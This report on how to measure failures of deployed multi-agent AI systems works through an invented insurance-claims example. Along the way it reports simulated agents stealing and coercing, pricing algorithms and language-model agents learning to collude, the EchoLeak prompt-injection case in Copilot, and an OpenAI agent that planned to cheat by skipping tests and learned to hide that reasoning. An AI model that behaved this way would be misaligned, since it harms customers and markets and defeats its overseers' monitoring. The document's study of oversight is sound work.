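When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible total utility. When the agents had to search for themselves, they made worse choices from longer lists of results. Lengthening the list from 3 to 100 businesses reduced total utility by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured the first offer they received, so the advantage of replying quickly was 10 to 30 times greater than that of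 making a good offer.

A controlled experiment is good at isolating an effect like this, since only the length of the list changed, but it is less useful for predicting what real shoppers would lose. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the decline comes partly from their own design decisions and may not be inherent to such markets. Their agents had five kinds of action, with no reviews or refunds. In a real market, the harm from favouring the first offer would depend on whether the quickest businesses were also poor value and whether the platform held back offers until several had arrived, neither of which we can learn from invented restaurants.

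In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI addressed the problem of short tests by running five simulated towns for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, with over 120 tools, lasting memories, a constitution, and live news and weather. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

All ten agents in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town survived without committing a crime, which the Emergence AI study defined as a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, reports 683 crimes over 15 days in the Gemini 3 Flash town and 183 in the Grok 4.1 Fast town, where every agent was dead after about four days. Both towns had about 46 crimes a day. Akkil and colleagues reported cumulative counts, so the Gemini town's total is much higher because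 it lasted longer.

According to Donmez, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves began to steal and coerce in the mixed town. This is good evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on which other agents are around it. It also shows how the safety factor can fail. A researcher who had tested only the all-Claude town would have recorded a crime rate of zero, and multiplying zero by any n would still have predicted no thefts in the mixed town.

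The towns provide much weaker evidence about rates. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say that the broad pattern held, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. The ten agents in a town influence one another constantly, so the 683 crimes are far from independent observations. The researchers also gave the agents a tool for arson, which deployed agents, such as an insurer's, are unlikely to have.

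Emergence AI released a second study in September 2026, which Inc. Russia describes as having eight towns of ten agents. Seven towns each used a single model, and one used a mix. The researchers subjected the towns to phishing attacks and false information. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false claims from other agents without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. An insurer's agents could plausibly make the first mistake, for example by passing on a false claim about a builder. The study shows how agents may react to false information, but the researchers decided when it would arrive, so the study can't show how often agents receive it in practice.

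### Objections to field data

Field data arrive only after the agents have acted on real systems, which is too late for some failures. An insurer can survive a few hundred wrong payments and learn from them, but if interacting agents brought down a national payment system, the logs would help only with rebuilding it. For failures that society can't tolerate even once, people have to rely on theory, simulation and deliberate attempts to break the system.

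Field data can still test the methods that people rely on in those cases. If a simulation predicts that 2 per cent of small errors will spread through three agents, but 10 per cent do so in the insurer's logs, the simulation's forecast for large errors deserves less trust. This assumes that small and large failures work in a similar way, which may be false if safeguards stop the small ones and only an unusual failure gets past them. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to an isolated test system, then to a limited pilot, and then to full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the organisation investigates before it continues, while any harm is still contained and reversible.

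Live systems have no control group unless the deployer creates one. If wrong payments fall after the insurer adds a second reviewer, the reviewer may be the cause, or the storm season may have ended. Companies also tend to put agents where they expect them to do well, which biases comparisons with work that people still do. A deployer can create a control group by assigning claims at random. If it introduces a change at one regional office after another, the offices still waiting provide a rough comparison.

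Laboratory studies often have the same weakness. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a result by Ao and colleagues (2026) that if one way of organising agents also gives them more tools, more retrieved material or longer transcripts, nobody can tell whether the organisation or the extra information caused the difference. They therefore gave five arrangements the same model, tools and prompt template, and had them forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. Three of their five advance predictions held up, but no difference between pairs of arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment was well controlled but had too few cases. A busy insurer would have enough cases, but could not control the differences between arrangements as well.

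Agents also change faster than researchers can study them. By the time someone has cleaned and labelled a year of logs, the insurer may have replaced the model twice. If even a new prompt makes a new agent, last year's failure rate describes a system that no longer exists. Published experiments go out of date just as quickly, but a company keeps collecting logs, so the insurer can write its analysis once and run it on every new version. Changes of model can also help locate the cause of a failure. If two reviewers kept missing the same errors through three models from different developers, the cause would more likely be how the insurer organises the work than any one model. A decision about the next version still always involves some extrapolation from the last.

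Rare failures are harder to deal with. The rule of thumb that 3,000 runs without a failure put the true rate below about one in a thousand depends on the runs being independent. If each run fails with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − r)^3000. The usual upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

A system that failed at this rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. To lower the bound to one in a million, the insurer would need about three million independent runs without a failure.

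The runs probably aren't independent, which loosens the bound. Suppose the 3,000 claims come in 30 batches of 100, and all the claims in a batch succeed or fail together because they share a prompt version and a type of damage. The insurer then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or roughly 10 per cent. When the runs in a batch are only partly correlated, a standard approximation from survey statistics estimates the effective number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same batch.

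| Correlation within a batch | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | about 275 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the bound and would be difficult to spot in the logs. Monoculture collapse would create this kind of correlation, so a clean record is least reassuring about one of the failures that the frameworks emphasise. Unnoticed failures also raise the bound. If monitoring caught only one failure in four, the bound for independent runs would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.

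The same arithmetic applies to simulations, but researchers can use them to deliberately create the conditions for a rare failure. They can then use field data to estimate how often those conditions occur. Suppose that, in simulation, both of the insurer's reviewers approve a new type of forged invoice 40 per cent of the time, and that past fraud investigations suggest such an invoice appears in one claim in 5,000. The estimated rate of joint failure is 0.4 × 1/5,000, or 80 in a million claims. The insurer would have to audit about 12,500 claims to expect one such case. This method replaces the arbitrary factor n with a frequency that the insurer can look up. However, the estimate is reliable only if the agents treat real forgeries as they treated the simulated ones, and it omits any failure whose trigger nobody thought to simulate.

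### Pricing algorithms: theory, simulation and field data

Economists have already used theory, simulation and field data to study the multi-agent risk that pricing programs will keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Game theory explains how high prices can last without an agreement. Imagine two petrol stations that each earn €1,000 a day if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,500 that day, but a price war follows and both earn €500 a day from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a station gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

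1,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,500 + 500δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. The same theory also allows ordinary competition, however, and can't determine which outcome a learning program would reach.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to test whether pricing programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. They usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. They earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring when there were two firms, and 56 per cent when there were four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own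 in response, and both then returned to high prices. This was strong evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as the theory requires.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of simulated periods to learn this. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would take almost 140 years to get through 500,000 periods. The simulation therefore did not show whether anything similar could happen in a real market.

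Assad and colleagues studied whether pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations. The stations have to report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had excellent price data. They had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt shifts, at around the same time, in how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because a station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its margins, they used adoption by the rest of its brand to help isolate the software's effect.

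Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, as they should have if the software had simply been better at forecasting demand. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same when only one adopted the software. The 28 per cent increase came where both had adopted it, and it began about a year later, as one would expect if the programs needed time to adapt to each other.

The study found an outcome similar to the simulated one, which made it hard to dismiss algorithmic collusion as an artefact of simulation. But it could not show which stations had actually installed the software, how the programs worked, or whether they punished undercutting as Calvano's simulated programs did, so the mechanism had to be inferred.

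Later work has made that inference less certain. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied online retailers of allergy medicines and showed that prices can rise without collusion when some firms' software reacts to rivals faster than other firms can. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that simulated prices depend heavily on how the programs learn. Programs that updated their estimates only for the price they had just charged tended towards high prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive prices. An economist who doesn't know which kind of program a petrol station uses can't tell which simulation applies to it.

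The prices that language-model agents set also depend on how the agents are configured. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on models such as GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents reached high prices quickly, without the long training that Q-learning needs, and apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices. To find out whether real sellers' agents do the same, investigators would need to know which sellers use such agents and what instructions they give them, and public price data include neither.

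## The records deployed systems leave, and what each can show

A company that runs its own agents can record far more about them than economists could learn from petrol prices, including the instructions it gave each agent, the messages the agents exchanged and the files they opened. The records it needs depend on the failure it wants to detect, as the insurer's burst-pipe claim illustrates.

### A hand-off that went wrong

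Suppose the claims system produces the log below. The log is invented, but its columns are based on a sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where each event has a timestamp and identifiers for the whole workflow, the current step, and the step that triggered it. All the events here share one workflow identifier, the claim number.

| Time | Step | Triggered by | Agent or person | Event | Status |
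|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 1 | – | Orchestrator | Asks whether the policy covers the damage | Completed |
| 10:02:19 | 2 | 1 | Coverage agent | Opens the policy, which covers burst pipes but excludes the floor | Completed |
| 10:02:24 | 3 | 2 | Coverage agent | Reports the damage as "covered" | Completed |
| 10:02:25 | 4 | 3 | Orchestrator | Requests a check of the builder's full quote, floor included | Completed |
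| 10:02:41 | 5 | 4 | Cost agent | Reports that $4,200 is a fair price | Completed |
| 10:02:43 | 6 | 5 | Orchestrator | Proposes a payment of $4,200 | Completed |
| 10:15:08 | 7 | 6 | Human adjuster | Approves the payment | Completed |

Three weeks later, an auditor finds that $1,300 of the payment was for the floor.

The status column would not have alerted anyone, because the agents finished in 32 seconds without an error or a retry. To diagnose the failure, the auditor needs the contents of steps 2 to 4. They show that the coverage agent retrieved the exclusion but left it out of its answer, and that the orchestrator then included the floor. That points to a communication failure. If the insurer had kept the messages but not the result of opening the policy, the auditor couldn't have ruled out that the coverage agent read the wrong document, in which case the error would have started inside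 one agent and cascaded.

The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* has fields for the calling agent, the agent it called, the outcome and the duration, but none for the text of the message. An insurer that used this format unchanged would know that the coverage agent had answered, but not what it said.

### What each record can test

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches the records that agents leave with the causes an investigator could identify from them. For example, a user's prompt can show that the task was ambiguous, and a change log can show that a recent update introduced a fault. The table below does the same for multi-agent failure modes, drawing partly on the data that Reid and colleagues suggest for analysing each of their six modes.

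| Record | What it can help to test | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Communication failures; conformity bias, if the log includes each agent's answer before it saw the others' | Whether an agent withheld something it should have sent; whether agreement came from a shared model |
| Tool calls and their results | Cascades, by locating the first wrong value; mixed motives, such as splitting a claim to avoid a check | Why the agent made the call |
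| Memory and chains of thought | Deficient theory of mind, through stated assumptions about other agents | Whether the stated reasoning drove the action |
| Configuration and model versions | Monoculture, by identifying agents that share a model | Whether those agents fail together |
| Operating measures (delay, retries, cost) | Miscoordination that causes loops, duplicated work or stalled hand-offs | Silent failures, including quick agreement on a wrong answer |
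| Human interventions | Any failure that people notice | Failures that people miss |
| Outcomes | Monoculture, through errors that two reviewers both missed; collusion, through prices or margins | Which mechanism produced the outcome |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Whether a failure mode occurs at all | How often it occurs |

Messages are the most direct evidence of poor coordination, but communication can also fail because an agent never sent a message. To find such a failure, an investigator has to compare what one agent knew with what another needed, which requires both agents' tool results and memory.

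Mixed motives are easier to see in actions than in conversation. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for a rise in split purchase orders while each agent still meets its own target. The insurer could look for agents splitting claims to keep each part below an approval limit. It would need to link the parts to the same incident, such as a burst pipe, and allow for legitimate splits, such as separate claims for a building and its contents.

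Records of human intervention depend on how carefully people check. If adjusters overrule 200 proposals in January and 100 in June, the agents may have improved, or the adjusters may have started to approve payments without reading the files. The insurer could find out by inserting a few files with known errors each month and counting how many the adjusters catch.

Public incident reports usually leave out the records investigators would most want. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack but don't include the intermediate prompts or the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures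 would need different fixes. The main public databases of AI incidents also lack activity logs, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. It seems to explain why an agent did something, which other records don't. If the coverage agent had written "the orchestrator already knows about the floor", an investigator would have good reason to suspect deficient theory of mind.

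The reasons an agent states may not reflect the computation that produced its action. Reid and colleagues warn that investigators may be measuring only the system's ability to generate plausible explanations. The problem is easiest to see when an agent states one plan and carries out another, but a stated reason can also match the action without having caused it.

Chains of thought have still exposed real misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. The same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can teach it to hide the behaviour. An explicit plan followed by the planned action is therefore fairly strong evidence of misconduct, while a chain of thought that shows no such plan is much weaker evidence that there was no misconduct.

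An insurer can check an agent's stated reason by replaying the case. It could run the case many times, with and without a line in the coverage agent's input stating that the orchestrator has not seen the policy. If the agent omits the exclusion equally often either way, its stated assumption probably wasn't the cause.

Reid and colleagues also describe a method that relies less on explanations. Each agent predicts what the others will do next, and a separate monitor compares the predictions with what happens. A company could log these predictions during a pilot, but asking for them might change how the agents behave, since it adds to their instructions.

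### From a log to evidence

To show how common a failure is or what causes it, the insurer needs, in addition to a detailed log, the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred, links between the agents' records, reliable timestamps, the system's configuration and a basis for comparison.

Counting every claim in the denominator can understate the risk. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, 8,000 of them under policies that cover only part of the damage, and the ambiguous word "covered" leads to 40 wrong payments. That is 0.04 per cent of all claims, but 0.5 per cent of the claims where this error could occur. If storms double the number of partly covered claims next year, wrong payments will probably double even though the agents perform no worse.

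Data retention rules can erase the total number of runs, which researchers need to calculate how often a problem occurs. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. A year later, a researcher would find the detected violations but not the ordinary runs. A company could avoid this by keeping daily counts of runs and hand-offs after it deletes their contents.

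A shared identifier connects the records of agents that worked on the same case. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose agents keep separate logs. One agent records an applicant's preliminary debt-to-income ratio as 32 per cent, another records a verified ratio of about 35 per cent, and nothing links the two entries. An examiner can see that no single agent looked up the applicant's protected characteristics, but can't reconstruct how the agents together reached the decision.

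Many organisations may have this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The paper suggests that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing from about three-quarters of deployments. That goes too far, because an organisation that could trace every action in its claims system but not in one experimental tool would not be counted in the 28 per cent.

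Investigators can recover some of the links between text and agents afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a method that identifies which agent wrote a piece of text, even without identifiers or markers of where each agent's turn begins. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, to the right agent. But the auditor needs a registry to use the method, and it can't reconstruct which agents communicated with each other. Recording the identifiers in the first place takes less work.

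Timestamps alone don't reliably establish the order of events. In the invented log, the coverage agent's answer and the orchestrator's next request are one second apart. If the agents ran on machines whose clocks differed by two seconds, the request could appear to come before the answer that triggered it. The "triggered by" column preserves the order, but the insurer still needs timestamps in order to match events with outside changes, such as a new version of the policy.

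The configuration includes the exact model version, prompts, tools and settings in use at the time. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers also keep change logs, which help investigators check whether an update introduced a problem. Configuration details can be missing even from a system designed for traceability. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a trace that links each agent's claim to have finished a task with the evidence for that claim. The trace didn't yet record which model produced each event, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether agents with the same model fail together.

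Even with a complete log, no one can blame a failure on the use of several agents without a comparison. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a team with a single agent, with people doing similar work, and with the system's own earlier performance. Suppose the insurer randomly assigns 10,000 claims to its team of agents and another 10,000 to a single agent with the same model, tools and information. The team makes 90 wrong payments and the single agent 50, a much larger difference than chance would usually produce. Dividing the work therefore seems to add about 40 wrong payments, though an insurer that looked only at the team's log might have blamed coordination for all 90.

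For a comparison like this, or one based on a staged release, the log also needs to record which version of the system handled each claim.

### What practitioners told NIST

Companies often lack the records and comparisons described above, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total, and divides monitoring after release into six categories.

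| Category | Question | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are payments correct? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do the agents respond without long delays? |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | Can an adjuster understand a proposed payment? |
| Security | Can the system resist attack and misuse? | Can a forged invoice manipulate the cost agent? |
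| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Do decisions meet insurance regulations? |
| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | Do some groups of customers lose out? |

None of the categories specifically covers interactions between agents. A misread hand-off would probably count as a functionality problem, while the scattered logs that prevented its diagnosis would count as an operational one. A company with a separate team for each category could miss the connection between the two problems.

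Several of the gaps Rao and colleagues found are especially serious for multi-agent systems. Participants struggled to log activity across distributed infrastructure, and one source in the review notes that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. Agent identifiers are not yet standardised. Companies often have no agreed baseline for normal performance, and verified correct answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The insurer waited three weeks for an audit to reveal one wrong payment.

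Incident reporting is similarly undeveloped. There is no settled definition of an AI incident, the databases use different criteria, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage. Participants also disagreed or had no answer on more basic questions, such as who should monitor, how often, and how much to automate.

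This is good evidence that practitioners run into these obstacles, but it doesn't show how many companies face each one. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the literature review stopped that June, so the findings are older than the publication date suggests. Rao and colleagues set no standard for agent logs. They say that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

### When no one holds the whole record

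An insurer that controls all its agents can fill many of these gaps. It has less control over the record when its orchestrator negotiates with a builder's agent. Suppose the two agents agree on $4,200 for a repair that should cost $3,000. The insurer has the messages, its own agent's memory and the budget it set. The builder has its agent's instructions and the lowest price it would have accepted. If the agents met on an online marketplace, the marketplace's operator has the offers but neither side's private information. The developers of the underlying models may have some inputs and outputs, or nothing if they agreed not to store their customers' data.

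The insurer can't tell from its own half of the record whether the builder's agent withheld the true cost, which would be a conflict over the price, or made an ordinary error by using an outdated price for materials. Testing for collusion would also require records from several rival builders.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues anticipated much of this problem in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could accompany an agent's request to another service and point to an "agent card" listing details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. The deployer can generally see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. Combining their logs could help researchers model how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another.

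Chan and colleagues also identified gaps that better logging by deployers would not fill. An agent may create other agents, and no reliable method existed for detecting this. People can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no deployer keeps a record.

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier framework to agents from different organisations. They place federated governance, where several organisations follow agreed rules, between systems that one organisation controls and fully open environments. A single organisation can require all its agents to use the same identifier. A federation could make shared identifiers and minimum periods for keeping records a condition of membership. In an open environment, an investigator may have to ask each owner separately for records, and any of them can refuse.

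*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a way for organisations to keep trustworthy records without sharing all their data. Each organisation keeps a signed log and can add entries but not remove them. An entry includes the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool the agent called and a hash of the details it sent to that tool. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes, so an auditor who later obtained the details could check that nobody had altered them. This matters because one of the agent incidents of 2026 involved falsified records.

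Hashes are much less useful for studying coordination. If the insurer's log contained only a hash of the coverage agent's answer, a researcher could not tell that the answer was ambiguous without the original text, which companies have privacy and commercial reasons to withhold. A signature also does not guarantee that an organisation recorded every action or that an entry was true when it was written.

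### Counting failures with a model judge

Even a researcher with complete logs can't read 100,000 transcripts, so a model judge may have to label most of them. A judge whose error rates seem small can still badly miscount failures when they are rare.

Suppose 1 per cent of the insurer's 100,000 transcripts, or 1,000, contain a coordination failure, and the judge flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. It then flags 900 transcripts with a failure and 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 without one, a total of 5,850, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct. If the insurer counted every flag as a failure, it would report a rate of 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true rate.

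*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of other transcripts that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share p is

p = cθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (c − f).

With the insurer's numbers, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1 per cent. The correction recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example assumes that the insurer knows both of the judge's error rates.

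Now suppose the insurer still believes that the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of failure-free transcripts, but the real figure is slightly different. The true failure rate is 1 per cent throughout the table.

| Real false-flag rate | Transcripts flagged | "Corrected" failure rate, assuming 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,860 | −0.2% |
| 5% | 5,850 | 1.0% |
| 6% | 6,840 | 2.2% |

An error of one percentage point can more than double the estimate or make it negative, which is impossible for a failure rate.

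The insurer would have to estimate the false-flag rate by having people label some transcripts. If the judge flagged 25 of 500 transcripts that people had found free of failures, the estimate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 7 per cent. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 3 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected estimate.

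The judge's error rates can also change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using the same calibration for several models assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them. If the insurer gave its agents a new model that wrote longer explanations, the judge might wrongly flag more of them, and the corrected failure rate would rise even if the agents performed just as well. The correction also becomes unstable when c and f are close together, because the judge is then hardly better than chance.

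The calibration sample must also resemble the full set of logs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing it with the same sampling method as the data it will be used to correct. Error rates measured on simple claims that were easy to collect may be wrong for long disputes between four agents.

When failures are rare, it can be more efficient to have people check the judge's flags. If they read a random 500 of the 5,850 flagged transcripts, they should find about 77 real failures. They could then estimate that the flagged transcripts contain roughly 700 to 1,100 failures, without assuming a false-flag rate. The 100 failures the judge missed are harder to count because they are spread among 94,150 unflagged transcripts, and reading 1,000 of those would turn up only about one.

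Some judges miss far more than 10 per cent. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated ordering agent that their company, Lumivate, had deployed for food and drink brands. Human reviewers read test conversations in full and compared their findings with those of the system's built-in checks. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, they flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't help there, because there are no flags from which to estimate the rate.

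The underlying judge had recorded many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described trouble with the shopping basket or the step where customers confirm an order. But the judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The software that decided whether a conversation had passed didn't use these scores.

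This was one company's study of a single agent, and a script generated the conversations, so the figures won't apply directly to an insurer. The pattern of misses is still relevant to multi-agent systems. The judge was better at catching faults visible in one reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on several turns, such as losing track of what the customer had agreed to buy. Hand-off failures also depend on the relation between steps. A judge that read each agent's part of the burst-pipe claim separately would find a correct reading of the policy, a reasonable request for a price check and a fair price, and could easily pass all three.

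## What has been measured in ordinary commercial use

Companies rarely publish their agents' logs, so most of what outsiders know about commercial agents comes from the people who build them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and focused on the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had a system in production and six were running pilots.

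### What builders report

Most of these systems are simple. A typical agent takes a few steps and then waits for a person, often an employee of the organisation that runs it. The survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by finding. The last column of the table gives a standard 95 per cent interval for each share.

| Finding about deployed systems | Share | Answers | Interval |
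|---|---|---|---|
| Take at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| Mainly serve people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 | 84–97% |
| Use human review to check quality | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |
| Use a model judge to check quality | 52% | 31 | 35–68% |
| Use only one model | 41% | 22 | 23–61% |

The third row shows that about three-quarters of respondents use human review. Respondents could tick every method built into their system, so this figure doesn't measure how heavily they rely on human review and isn't enough to support Pan and colleagues' summary that teams depend primarily on human evaluation.

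The intervals allow only for the chance variation of a random sample, but the researchers did not draw systems at random. They began with teams at large technology companies in their own professional networks, then found more through agent-focused events. They distributed the survey through a Berkeley conference and online course, a practitioners' meetup and social media. People who had worked on several systems had to choose either the one they knew best or the one closest to full use. The 86 systems also exclude any that companies had withdrawn, so the results would omit an insurer that had switched off its claims agents because they kept paying for floors that the policy excluded.

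Pan and colleagues acknowledge the sampling problem and present their findings as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. Outsiders can read the questionnaire and interview guide but can't check the answers, because the cases are anonymous and the researchers relied on teams' accounts without auditing the systems.

The survey had no question about whether a system contains several agents, so it can't show how many do. The closest question was how many different models work together on one task. Of the 22 systems with an answer, nine used one model and 13 used more than one. These counts don't show the number of agents, because three agents can share one model, and a single voice agent may need one model for language and another for speech.

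The interviews are more informative. In four of the 20 cases, a planning agent split requests among specialised agents, much as the orchestrator does in the insurance example. A fifth team used separate agents to generate and verify work. At least a quarter of the interviewed teams therefore had a multi-agent system, but the sample is too small and selective to generalise to the industry.

Most of the interviewed teams gave their agents little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 systems followed a structured workflow. One insurance agent always looked up the coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It could decide that a case needed a person, but it couldn't change the overall plan. The only system that explored freely ran in an isolated test environment. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. A fixed sequence should prevent two agents from waiting for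 each other forever, but it would not stop an ambiguous word such as "covered" from passing from the first step to the second.

Respondents also ranked five categories of problem: technical performance (which includes reliability), data and models, integration and testing, transparency, and compliance. Of the 29 who answered, 11 ranked technical performance first. None of the five descriptions mentions coordination between agents. A team whose agents misread each other's messages would probably have counted this as a reliability problem, and the rankings would not distinguish it from a single agent's mistake.

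Other surveys have similar limits. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in one software organisation. Of 33 respondents, 32 said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review, but the question did not separate what a tool could do from what people used it for. One set of notes described having one model check another's output, a possible defence against monoculture, but gave no evidence that this made the results more accurate.

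In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Twelve per cent supervised the agent closely even for testing, and 13 per cent let it work independently even for planning. Two companies could therefore use the same agents for the same job and risk quite different failures.

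### Developers' own usage data

A developer can measure some of what its models do without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from software that customers have built on Anthropic's models, and on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the data with a privacy-preserving method.

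In the customer sample, 80 per cent of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Long tasks are also overrepresented, since a coding agent that edits a file 50 times has 50 chances to enter the sample.

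The main limitation for studying multi-agent risks is that Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions. In the burst-pipe example, it might see the coverage agent open the policy and the orchestrator request a price check without knowing that both were part of the same claim. It therefore can't tell from this sample whether information was lost when one agent passed it to another.

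Anthropic groups similar actions into clusters and drops any cluster with too few tool calls or customers, so a coordination failure that affected only a handful of companies might not appear in the published results. Anthropic also cannot always distinguish real use from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest clusters were security evaluations.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

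Users also changed how they supervised the agent. New users let it proceed without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work as a whole, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

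People interrupt for many reasons, so the 9 per cent is not a failure rate. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories don't show whether the trouble was caused by a subagent, which is an agent that Claude Code gives part of a task. If a subagent withheld a result and the user had to supply it, the interruption could be counted under missing context.

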